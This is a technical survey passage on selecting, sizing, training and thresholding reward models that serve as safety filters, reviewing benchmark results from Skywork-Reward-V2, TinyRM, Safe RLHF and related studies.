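The test is more worthwhile when the dataset is small. Kumar and colleagues' cleaned set has 10,931 pairs, fewer than the smallest set in the controlled runs on values. A filter trained on that many pairs will probably keep most of the base model's preferences that the pairs don't directly contradict.

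### Starting from an existing reward model

A developer can also start from a public reward model and train it further on a few safety pairs. The public model has already learned from far more comparisons than most developers could collect, but the further training can change its scores a lot, even if the new pairs look harmless.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They tested it on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice on subjects such as money, medicine and home repairs. It scored the sound advice higher in every pair, by an average of 37 points. They then trained it for one epoch on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the more polite one was labelled as chosen.

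After this training, sound advice's average lead over harmful advice fell to 3 points. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. Any threshold set on the original scores would have been useless. The training loss included a centring penalty, which may explain part of the drop. Puri and Prakash also found that the hidden states of sound and harmful answers had become much more alike at the token used for scoring.

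In other runs, the harmful answer was labelled as chosen in 1,000 medical or financial pairs. The resulting models preferred harmful advice in 88% to 98% of the test pairs, most of which covered subjects outside the training data. Yet their safety scores on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, fell by only 7 to 11 points and stayed above 85, so those scores alone would have revealed little of the damage.

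An existing reward model is a reasonable starting point if its developer's idea of a better response is close to the one the filter needs. It may then be best to leave the model unchanged and only choose a threshold. After further training on a narrow set of pairs, the model needs a new threshold and a test on subjects outside that set. Mislabelled pairs are also more dangerous in such a set than in a large mixture. An instruct checkpoint has no earlier reward training to lose, and the filter's developer can mix safety pairs with ordinary ones from the start.

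### Choosing with a limited budget

The whole study by Ahrabian and colleagues took about 4,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia A6000 cards. With 40 models, two methods and ten learning rates, that works out at under 6 hours per run on average, though an 8-billion-parameter model takes longer than a small one. Four candidates with three learning rates each would need 12 runs, or roughly 70 hours at that average. A developer with that much computing time can do the following:

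1. **List instruct checkpoints from at least three families.** They should be similar in size and fit the memory available for the filter. Pretrained-only checkpoints can be left out unless there are hundreds of thousands of pairs to train on. The list should include recent models, because the published comparisons mostly cover models from 2024.

2. **Use public benchmarks to remove weak candidates.** Instruction-following and coding scores are easy to find and were among the useful predictors. A difference of 2 or 3 points is no reason to drop a model.

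3. **Train each remaining candidate on the same sample of the real data.** A few thousand pairs is enough for a first comparison. The sample should contain pairs of safe and unsafe responses, over-refusal pairs and some ordinary ones. It's important to use the same loss as in the final training, since regression and Bradley-Terry can favour different base models. Trying three learning rates avoids rejecting a good model because one setting didn't suit it.

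4. **Compare safety and over-refusal separately.** For each candidate, the developer should choose the learning rate and number of epochs by these two results and not by an overall average.

5. **Count the pairs on which two candidates disagree.** Suppose that on 1,000 test pairs only the first model is right on 40 and only the second is right on 20. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 70 tries if the two were equally good. A split of 33 to 27 or worse would happen about half the time, and then the choice can rest on speed, memory or licence terms.

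6. **Test the two best candidates on the generator's own responses.** People should label a few hundred of these as safe or unsafe. If the candidates are still close, the one from a different family than the generator is a sensible choice, because reward models tend to favour the writing of their relatives. The test of independence and relationships fits here too.

7. **Repeat the winner's training with another random seed before using all the data.** If the two seeds differ by as much as the two best candidates did, the comparison hasn't shown which base model is better.

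If the budget allows only one training run, the safest choice is an instruct checkpoint that others have already turned into a good safety reward model. Among models of about 8 billion parameters, the evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It did well on safety in all three data settings that Malik and colleagues tested, and it is the base of the best reward model in their ranking. However, it scored only 69.5% on RewardBench's safety section in the Bradley-Terry runs on fewer than 10,000 pairs without safety examples, so even a good base model needs suitable pairs.

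## Choosing the size

A larger reward model usually ranks responses better but takes more compute to run on each one. How much accuracy the extra parameters add depends on the training pairs. Safety scores rise steadily as models grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters when there are tens of millions of carefully checked pairs, but going from 8 to 70 billion has brought no clear gain with a few hundred thousand pairs. Models below half a billion parameters can do well on safety if they specialise in it.

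### Skywork-Reward-V2 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues trained seven Skywork-Reward-V2 models of different sizes on the same 26 million pairs, so their results are the best evidence on size. The table gives the models' results on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and the harmlessness part of RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of real-world task. In the RewardBench 2 test, a model must score a response that declines above three that comply. In the part of RMB used here, it must score the best response to a prompt above several worse ones. GPT-4 rated RMB's responses against principles written for each prompt, and people checked the data.

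| Base model | RewardBench 2 safety | Error rate | Failed prompts out of 450 | RMB harmlessness | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.4 | 15.6% | 70 | 69.1 | 30.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.1 | 10.9% | 49 | 72.2 | 27.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.2 | 7.8% | 35 | 75.1 | 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 6.0% | 27 | 75.8 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87.3 | 12.7% | 57 | 73.2 | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.1 | 6.9% | 31 | 76.2 | 23.8% |
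| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 3.3% | 15 | 82.8 | 17.2% |

On RewardBench 2, each doubling in the size of the Qwen3 models removed between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining errors. The Llama models' errors fell by nearly half with each step up in size. The Qwen3 models gained much less on RMB, where a doubling removed about 6% of the errors on average and the step from 4 to 8 billion parameters barely changed the score.

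The model family mattered about as much as the size. Llama 3.2 3B came within a point of Qwen3 8B on both tests, with less than half the parameters. Switching from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B removed more errors than switching from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 8B.

A model fails a RewardBench 2 prompt when it scores at least one of the three complying responses above the refusal. The 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore lost between 5.2% and 15.6% of the individual comparisons. Neither the error rates above nor this range measures the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that would pass a threshold.

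The two tests can also rank models differently. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 96.9 on RewardBench 2 safety, far above the new 0.6-billion-parameter model, but its score of 59.9 on RMB harmlessness was 9 points below the smaller model's. A model can do well on the RewardBench 2 items just by recognising refusals, while RMB probably depends more on finer differences between responses. A developer who tests only refusals could easily pick the wrong model.

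The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is relevant to threshold filters, although its questions aren't about safety. High scores require a clear gap between right and wrong answers, and a threshold needs the same kind of gap between safe and unsafe responses. Scores rose sharply with model size. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3 models scored 34.0, 48.7, 67.4 and 72.9, and the Llama models scored 43.1, 67.7 and 81.2. A model with 0.6 billion parameters may be good enough for best-of-N but a poor choice for a threshold.

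Few small projects have 26 million pairs. The human part of the curation took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months, and training used 64 Nvidia H800 processors. The trained models are public, though, so a developer can benefit from those pairs by starting from one of the models. A developer who starts from an ordinary instruct checkpoint with 10,000 pairs probably won't match the scores in the table at any model size.

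### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Malik and colleagues trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of two base models on the same set of roughly 350,000 preference pairs, combined from Tülu and Skywork. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

| Base model | Safety | Factuality | Focus | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89.6 | 74.3 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
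| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.4 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | 89.8 | 73.3 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B, supervised | 86.9 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 72.2 |

The larger models were better at spotting factual errors and did much better on Ties, but they scored slightly lower on safety. The safety gaps are about 5 and 13 prompts out of 450, so chance could explain both. With the Tülu pairs alone, the larger Tülu model was 2 points ahead. The smaller models also had a tuning advantage, because the team tried many settings on them but only the most promising ones on the 70-billion-parameter models. Nearly nine times the parameters brought no clear safety benefit, though the results don't show that larger models are worse at safety.

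Some evidence does favor larger models. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 96.4 on safety, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on the first Skywork-Reward collection scored 93.3. INF-ORM's training data came largely from the same collection, but its developers changed the loss function, so the extra parameters may not explain the whole gap.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 results cover models up to 8 billion parameters and rest on about 75 times as many pairs as the comparison by Malik and colleagues, which starts at 8 billion. Safety gains from size may level off at around 8 billion, or they may need more data to appear. In either case, 8 billion parameters is a more practical size than 70 billion for a small filter, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost four times as long to score responses and Llama 3.1 8B has matched the best 70-billion-parameter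 model on this test.

### More pairs, or better ones

The clearest comparison of datasets is between two reward models that both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first Skywork-Reward model was trained on about 80,000 pairs, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model was trained on 26 million. The V2 model had an error rate of 3.3% on RewardBench 2 safety, compared with 6.7% for the first model. On RMB harmlessness, it scored 82.8, compared with 56.8 for a revised version of the first model.

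That 26-point gain is nearly four times the gain on RMB from increasing the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Even the new 0.6-billion-parameter model outscored the old 8-billion-parameter one by 12 points. Part of the improvement may just be closer agreement with GPT-4's ratings, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in RMB and its successor GPT-4o was among the models that labelled the Skywork pairs.

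A similar comparison on general ability is possible with Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version on their curated pairs, and it averaged 74.0 across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.8 for another team's reward model on the same base. The 9-billion-parameter version trained on the curated pairs averaged 82.8. Better data and a larger model therefore each added 8 or 9 points, although the other team also used a different training loss. A newer generation of model can also help. Gemma 3 1B scored 76.3, higher than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

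Averages like these can hide a weakness in safety. Liu and colleagues point out that their 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than INF-ORM, the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model (75.2 to 73.8). But on RewardBench 2 safety it scores 89.1 to INF-ORM's 96.4, so it makes about three times as many errors. Good data made up for its smaller size on most benchmarks, but not on this one.

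A smaller set of preference pairs can be better for safety than a larger one. When Malik and colleagues replaced the 270,000 Tülu pairs with the 80,000 Skywork pairs, which include safety examples, safety scores rose by 5 to 9 points on all five base models they tested at 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also found that training on only part of either collection lowered performance, so more pairs do help if they are suitable.

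A few hundred thousand good pairs may be enough to train a strong general model. In a preliminary run, an 8-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM's average score on six benchmarks after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair collection. Liu and colleagues give example prices of $0.50 for a pair verified by a person and $0.05 for one labelled by a language model with human-verified examples in its prompt. At those prices, 50,000 human-verified pairs and 500,000 model-labelled pairs would cost $50,000 in total. That is a lot for a small project, but a developer pays for labels once, whereas a larger filter costs more for every response it scores.

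### TinyRM, a family of models below half a billion parameters

The smallest models with good safety results work differently from the others. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built the TinyRM family from ModernBERT, an encoder with versions of 150 and 400 million parameters. Llama and Qwen are decoders, in which each token's hidden state draws only on earlier text. In an encoder it draws on the text both before and after. Developers pretrain encoders by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in, and TinyRM turns the choice between two responses into the same kind of task:

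1. The program writes an instruction, such as "Which response is safer?"
2. It adds both responses, labelled Choice 0 and Choice 1.
3. It ends the text with "The better option is choice", followed by a hidden word.
4. The encoder reads everything at once and predicts the hidden word, which should be 0 or 1.

Training minimises the usual loss for predicting a word. If $x$ is the instruction and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the responses, the loss for one pair is

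$$\ell = -\log P(\text{correct digit} \mid x, y_0, y_1)$$

Pan also tried the standard method for encoders, which puts a classification head on the hidden states, and a version that labelled every token as chosen or rejected, but both did worse.

Pan trained the safety specialists for one epoch on about 42,000 pairs, 15,200 from Skywork and 26,900 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and froze some of the lower layers to preserve what the encoder had learned in pretraining. Pan also trained a separate model on the combined safety, chat and reasoning pairs. The scores below cover the safety section of the original RewardBench, which has 740 pairs.

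| Model | Parameters | Training pairs | Safety | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM safety specialist | 400 million | 42,000 | 89.3 | 10.7% |
| TinyRM safety specialist | 150 million | 42,000 | 78.4 | 21.6% |
| TinyRM, all domains | 400 million | 279,000 | 79.2 | 20.8% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | not given | 92.8 | 7.2% |

The larger specialist scores within 4 points of a model 175 times its size. Always picking the refusal would score only 66%, so the specialist can't be relying on that rule. Even if it chose correctly in all 490 pairs where the right answer is a harmless reply or refusal, it must also have chosen correctly in about 170 of the 250 over-refusal pairs.

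However, Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is unfair. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately. For the tattoo-gun request, it has to give the refusal a high score and the building guide a low one, so it needs a consistent scale. TinyRM receives both responses together and only has to identify the refusal. These scores don't show how many points that advantage adds.

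TinyRM also can't be used directly as a threshold filter, because it compares two responses and has no score for a single one. Its output depends on the alternative, so a vague answer about drugs might get a high probability when paired with a detailed recipe and a low one when paired with a refusal. A developer could compare every response with the same stock refusal and use the probability as a score. But it's not clear what the model should output when the choice is between a refusal and a harmless poem, and Pan didn't test this use.

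Best-of-N would be easier. In a knockout among 16 responses, TinyRM would need 15 comparisons, each covering two responses. Running each comparison in both orders would guard against a bias towards Choice 0 but take twice the compute. The winner could still depend on how the responses were paired, because the model could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Scoring each response separately would avoid such cycles.

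### What specialising adds

At 400 million parameters, the model trained only on safety data scored 10 points higher than the model trained on all domains. A safety-only model with 150 million parameters almost matched the 400-million-parameter all-domain model, so specialising made up for most of the difference in size.

Both models trained once on the same 42,000 safety pairs, and the all-domain model also trained once on 237,000 others, so a lack of safety data can't explain the gap. The extra pairs must have interfered, or the training settings suited safety less well. More than half of the full set came from HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness pairs are one likely source of conflict.

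Larger models seem to handle mixed preference data better. When Malik and colleagues added the general Tülu pairs to the Skywork ones, the changes in safety scores for their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ranged from a 1.8-point gain to a 4.4-point loss, well short of a 10-point loss. The benchmarks differ, but this pattern is consistent with small models having less capacity to learn several kinds of judgment.

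Pan averaged the specialists' weights to get a generalist, but the resulting model was not good in every domain. A safety filter may not need to be a generalist, since other tools can handle chat quality and mathematics, but it still needs over-refusal pairs in its training data.

### Small encoders and decoders on HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared small reward models that score each response separately. They fine-tuned ten public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using the Bradley-Terry loss and low-rank updates. Pairwise accuracy on the dataset's 8,550 test pairs ranged from 60% to 72%. The table shows six of the ten models.

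| Starting model | Type | Parameters | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, tuned for helpfulness | decoder | 70 million | 60% |
| E5-large | encoder | 335 million | 67% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large reward model | encoder | 435 million | 72% |
| GPT-2 Large harmlessness reward model | decoder | 774 million | 62% |
| Pythia reward model | decoder | 6.9 billion | 69% |
| Starling reward model | decoder | 7 billion | 70% |

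The 435-million-parameter encoder, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), beat two models about 16 times its size, but it had already learned from choices by the same annotators. Its model page lists HH-RLHF among its training datasets. Oprea and Bâra don't discuss this overlap.

There's no sign that the OpenAssistant model was trained on the test pairs. According to its model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the developers made their own split only for datasets that lacked one. HH-RLHF comes with a test set, which they probably left out of training. Four of the other nine models were also already reward models and may have had a similar advantage.

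Earlier training can matter as much as size. In *Reward model based deberta-v3-large-tasksource-nli*, the developer sileod reports a score of 75.2% on HH-RLHF. OpenAssistant's model, which has the same architecture, scored 69.3% on the same test without further training. Sileod's base model had first learned language inference, the task of telling whether one statement follows from another. In Oprea and Bâra's results, a smaller DeBERTa scored 68% with inference training and 66% without it. Both results fit the finding by Ahrabian and colleagues that language-inference scores help predict reward model quality.

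Oprea and Bâra also gave the models four extra numbers for each response: its length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator and its similarity to the prompt. This raised the winner's score from 72% to 83%, and adding toxicity alone raised it to 78%. Gains this large are surprising because, by their analysis, all four numbers are distributed almost identically among chosen and rejected responses. The refusal indicator also marked about 72% of responses as refusals, which is implausible for a dataset of mostly ordinary requests for help. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone chooses a smaller model based on it.

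Comparing model sizes on HH-RLHF gives little evidence about how large a safety filter should be. Most of the pairs concern helpfulness. Annotators also often disagree about which response is better, and this disagreement limits every model's accuracy and hides some of the benefit of size.

A small model can also look strong because it was trained on data like the test data. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, an undated model card, reports 70.3% accuracy for a 184-million-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by a language model. OpenAssistant's much larger model scored 60.1%. The card attributes the small model's lead to its training on other UltraFeedback pairs. The small model got only 6 of 15 human-judged pairs right, though 15 pairs are far too few to measure its accuracy.

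### Deciding between a larger model and more data

The 3-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 looks like the best general-purpose starting point in the published results, given both safety performance and size. It nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version on both safety tests and takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version is the safer choice if memory allows, especially for a threshold filter. Below 1 billion parameters, a developer should plan to use a model specialized for safety and test it on the generator's own responses before relying on it.

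A fair comparison of model sizes requires tuning the learning rate for each. In their early experiments, Liu and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for 8-billion-parameter models and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for smaller ones. Pan's best safety-specialist models used 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 million parameters and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 150 million. Rates this high can fail, as when a run of the 184-million-parameter DeBERTa model at 5 × 10⁻⁵ ended at 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A small model that does this badly may only need a lower rate.

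A developer can use four training runs to decide whether to spend money on a larger model or on more labels. The developer trains a small model and a larger one, each once on half of the preference pairs and once on all of them, then tests all four resulting models on the same 1,000 or more held-out safety and over-refusal pairs.

Suppose the small model's error rate falls from 12% with half the pairs to 9% with all of them, while the larger model's falls from 10% to 8.5%. The extra pairs have narrowed the gap between the models from 2 points to half a point, so collecting more pairs is a better choice than switching to the larger model. If the small model instead stays at 12% while the larger one falls from 10% to 7%, more pairs of the same kind probably won't help the small one, and the larger model is worth its running cost.

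## Turning scores into a decision to block

Suppose a reward model scores one safe and one unsafe response to each of two prompts.

| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −2 | −4 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 |

The safe response scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Yet no threshold separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones, because the filter would have to allow a response that scores −2 and block one that scores 1. A threshold of −3 lets through the unsafe response to prompt B, a threshold of 2 blocks the safe response to prompt A, and a threshold of 0 makes both mistakes.

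The scores for prompt B are all 5 points higher than those for prompt A, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent this offset. A developer can choose the threshold that does the least harm, subtract from each score another score with the same offset, or train the model with labels that set the same zero point for all prompts.

### Tuning the threshold on labelled responses

The simplest way to choose a blocking threshold leaves the reward model unchanged. The generator answers a few hundred prompts like those expected in use, and people label each response safe or unsafe. The developer then counts how many unsafe responses every possible threshold would let through and how many safe ones it would block. After choosing a threshold, the developer should test it on a second set of labelled responses, because the error rates measured on the first set will be too low.

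The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, before using a reward model for safety decisions. A common version fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the labelled responses:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid r) = \sigma(a\,r + b)$$

If letting an unsafe response through is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, the filter should block a response when its chance of being unsafe is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Above that threshold, ten times the chance that the response is unsafe exceeds the chance that it is safe.

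A calibration layer can't fix the problem in the example above. It gives a higher probability of safety to a higher score, so the unsafe response to prompt B will always be rated safer than the safe response to prompt A. Separate thresholds would work, such as −3 for prompts like A and 2 for prompts like B, but the developer would then need a reliable way to sort prompts into groups and enough labelled responses in each group.

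Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, chose thresholds by reading a range of samples. The study used OpenAssistant's 435-million-parameter reward model to score responses from four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, one with DPO on its pairs, and one with both. A response counted as harmful if it scored below −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2. The study measured harmlessness and helpfulness on 50 prompts each, and the harmlessness prompts all contained "kill", "murder" or "rape".

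| Version of OPT-350M | Harmless | Average score on harmlessness prompts | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 42% | −3.60 | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% |

The harmlessness figures are too uncertain to rank the four versions. The widest gap, between 48% and 36%, is a difference of six responses out of 50, and a percentage from a sample that small has a margin of error of about 14 points. The average scores differ by at most 0.16 points. The version with the lowest average had the second-highest share of harmless responses, so a slightly different threshold could change the order. The threefold rise in helpfulness is too large to be chance, although it also depends on the reward model's scores.

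It's also unclear whether a score below −3 means a response is harmful. Pant notes that the pretrained model gave some empty or irrelevant responses, which tend to get very low scores even though an empty response can't hurt anyone. OpenAssistant's model learned from general preferences, so a single threshold on its scores catches unhelpful responses as well as dangerous ones. Labeling the 200 responses to the harmlessness prompts by hand would have taken an afternoon or so and shown how often harmless responses scored below −3.

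### Subtracting the score of a refusal

An offset that affects every response to a prompt also affects a refusal. The filter can therefore score a stock refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$, to the same prompt and subtract:

$$d(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the refusal scores −3 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B. Subtracting the refusal's score from each response's score gives a difference $d$ of 1 for both safe responses and −1 for both unsafe ones, so a threshold of zero separates them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(d)$ is the chance that an annotator would prefer the response to the refusal, which is 73% for the safe responses and 27% for the unsafe ones.

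Researchers developed this kind of subtraction for reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) averages the preference probability over $M$ reference responses to make it more stable:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

A filter can do the same with several differently worded refusals, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one odd phrase. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) calls a single constant reference for all prompts "fundamentally not meaningful", for the same reason a single threshold fails in the example. In its helpfulness experiment, passing scores through a log-sigmoid curve with a constant reference did not improve the generator. Subtracting a reference without the curve didn't help either, so the experiment is weak evidence about filters.

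Using a refusal as the reference can let unsafe responses through on harmless prompts. Suppose prompt B asks how to treat a child's fever, and the unsafe response recommends too large a dose. A refusal is a poor answer here and might score −1. The safe response then has a difference of 4 and the unsafe one a difference of 2, so both pass. Raising the threshold to 3 would block the unsafe response, but also the safe response to prompt A. Subtracting the refusal's score removes the original offset but adds a new one that depends on how bad a refusal would be for that prompt.

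The reference can instead be a typical response from the generator, as in the 2024 paper. Comparing against that reference only shows whether a response is better than usual. If the generator usually complies with a dangerous request, a slightly milder version of the same instructions will pass. Subtracting a refusal's score is most useful when the filter handles mainly dangerous requests, and it adds only one forward pass per prompt for each reference.

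### The cost model of Safe RLHF

Safety labels on individual responses can set the score's zero point during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used these labels to train a cost model alongside an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Their annotators labelled and ranked responses in the same way as those for BeaverTails, which came from the same Peking University group.

A cost model reverses the usual direction of the scores: higher means more harmful. In each pair, write $y_h$ for the response that annotators judged more harmful and $y_l$ for the less harmful one. Each response also has a sign $s$, which is +1 if its label is unsafe and −1 if its label is safe. The loss for one pair is

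$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too, each between a labeled response $y$ and an imagined response $y_0$ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the cost is zero. If $y$ is unsafe, the chance that it is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(y)-0)$, or $\sigma(C(y))$. If $y$ is safe, the chance that $y_0$ is more harmful is $\sigma(0-C(y))$, or $\sigma(-C(y))$. These are the two values of $\sigma(s\,C(y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, since only its cost appears in the loss. That cost is zero for every prompt, so the labels give the scores of different prompts a common reference point.

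The opening example shows the effect. Reversing the signs of the scores turns them into costs, and the last two rows show those costs after shifting them by −3 for prompt A and +2 for prompt B.

| | Cost of safe response | Cost of unsafe response | Pair loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, original | 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 2.15 |
| Prompt B, original | −3 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| Prompt A, shifted | −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
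| Prompt B, shifted | −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The shift doesn't change the pair losses, but it cuts the total label loss from 3.51 to 1.25. A threshold of zero then works for both prompts.

Dai and colleagues built their models on LLaMA-7B, an early pretrained model from Meta. They ran three rounds, collecting new responses from the latest generator for each. They trained for two epochs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and, from the second round on, added a small penalty on the square of each score. They also trained a "unified" model on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

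| Cost model | Ranks pairs as annotators did | Right side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

*BeaverTails* reports 74.37% accuracy for ranking and the same 95.62% for the sign. Its helpfulness model's accuracy of 78.13% also exactly matches the first round of *Safe RLHF*. The two papers describe the starting model differently, but the figures almost certainly come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

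The ranking figures are better than they look because annotators agreed with each other on just 66.5% of safety preferences. This implies that even a perfect model would match only about 79% of one annotator's choices.

The 95.62% accuracy deserves more caution, since the agreement rate in the larger BeaverTails release implies that a single annotator's safety label is right only about 90% of the time. Stricter quality control on the first batch might explain the difference. Each response also appeared in several pairs, so the score might be inflated by responses that were in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to about 85% once the researchers added prompts designed to defeat the latest generator, and that figure is more realistic for a filter that faces new attacks.

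When Dai and colleagues trained the generator, they required its average cost to stay below 0 in the first round and below −3 in the next two. A limit on the average doesn't protect against individual bad responses. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) tested generators on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with five responses each. Its preferred version met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but the costs had a spread of 16.70. The first generator from *Safe RLHF* had an average of −11.64 and a spread of 10.14. If these spreads are standard deviations and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the preferred version's responses and 13% of the *Safe RLHF* generator's would be above zero. A filter with a limit of zero would catch all of these because it applies the limit to each response.

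The labels fix a cost model's zero point, but the rankings also help when the model is used to train a generator. Ji and colleagues tested this by replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, and training a generator against them. GPT-4 judged the resulting generator less harmful than the original Alpaca-7B in 64.5% of comparisons at best, compared with 82.6% when the training used the cost model. With rankings, the cost model can reward a generator for becoming less harmful even while its responses are still unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold benefits less from rankings, though graded costs make it easier to move the threshold later.

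### A zero point from rejected pairs

Rho and Lee let annotators reject every response and give that choice a score of zero. With two responses, the chance of rejection is

$$P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A score above zero means annotators would usually prefer the response to no response. If two tattoo-gun guides score −2 and −1, annotators can be expected to reject both 67% of the time and pick the better one only 24% of the time.

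Each score is relative to what annotators would accept for that prompt, so the standard for "good enough" can differ between prompts. However, unless annotators are told to judge only safety, "acceptable" covers other qualities too, so a safe but dull answer could score below zero.

Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing such data. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 20% of comparisons and choose each response in 40%. If a developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third, every score falls by log 2, or 0.69 points, and some acceptable responses drop below zero. Oversampling unsafe responses in data with safe/unsafe labels also moves the boundary. After any rebalancing, the developer should reset the threshold using responses in their natural proportions.

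### Can rankings push a safe response above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model has a structural flaw. Five responses to a prompt have only five safety labels but can form ten pairs. They say the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost just because another response is even safer.

Their toy case has a very safe response with a cost fixed at $C_1 = -0.9$ and a second safe response with an unknown cost $C_2$. Annotators always judge the second one more harmful. With ten comparisons and five labels, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is

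$$-10\log\sigma(C_2-C_1) - 5\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The comparisons push $C_2$ up and the labels push it down. The two balance when

$$10\,\big(1-\sigma(C_2+0.9)\big) = 5\,\sigma(C_2)$$

Pandit and colleagues correctly give a solution of about 0.1 (more exactly, 0.12). A filter with a threshold of zero would block this safe response.

The result depends on holding $C_1$ at −0.9, but $C_1$ can change in real training. Lowering it reduces both its own label loss and the comparison loss. The table shows the best value of $C_2$ as $C_1$ falls. The last column counts a label for each comparison, as the *Safe RLHF* loss does.

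| $C_1$ | Best $C_2$ with 10 comparisons, 5 labels | Best $C_2$ with 10 comparisons, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| −1.1 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| −2 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| −4 | −1.61 | −2.00 |

Once $C_1$ is below about −1.1, the second response also has a negative cost. If nothing holds $C_1$ in place, both costs keep falling.

The second problem is the number of labels. *Safe RLHF* includes both responses' labels in the loss for every pair, so each added comparison also adds label terms. With one label term for $C_2$ per comparison, the best $C_2$ is exactly half of $C_1$, so it is negative whenever $C_1$ is. The toy case also applies all ten comparisons to the same two responses, although five responses form ten different pairs, only one of which contains both.

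If each response can have its own cost and every safe response ranks below every unsafe one, the best fit never gives a safe response a positive cost, however many responses there are. Suppose the highest cost among the safe responses is positive. Only comparisons with other safe responses push that cost up, and because their costs are no higher, each pushes with a strength of at most 0.5. Each of those comparisons also brings a label that pushes the cost down with a strength above 0.5, so lowering the cost reduces the loss. A real network can still give a safe response a positive cost, but the cause is that its parameters are shared between responses and its training labels contain errors, not the number of comparisons.

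In another example in the paper, the *Safe RLHF* loss is 12.2 even though the model orders a safe and an unsafe response correctly, because the example puts the safe response in the position meant for the more harmful one. With the two responses in the right positions, the loss is 0.44.

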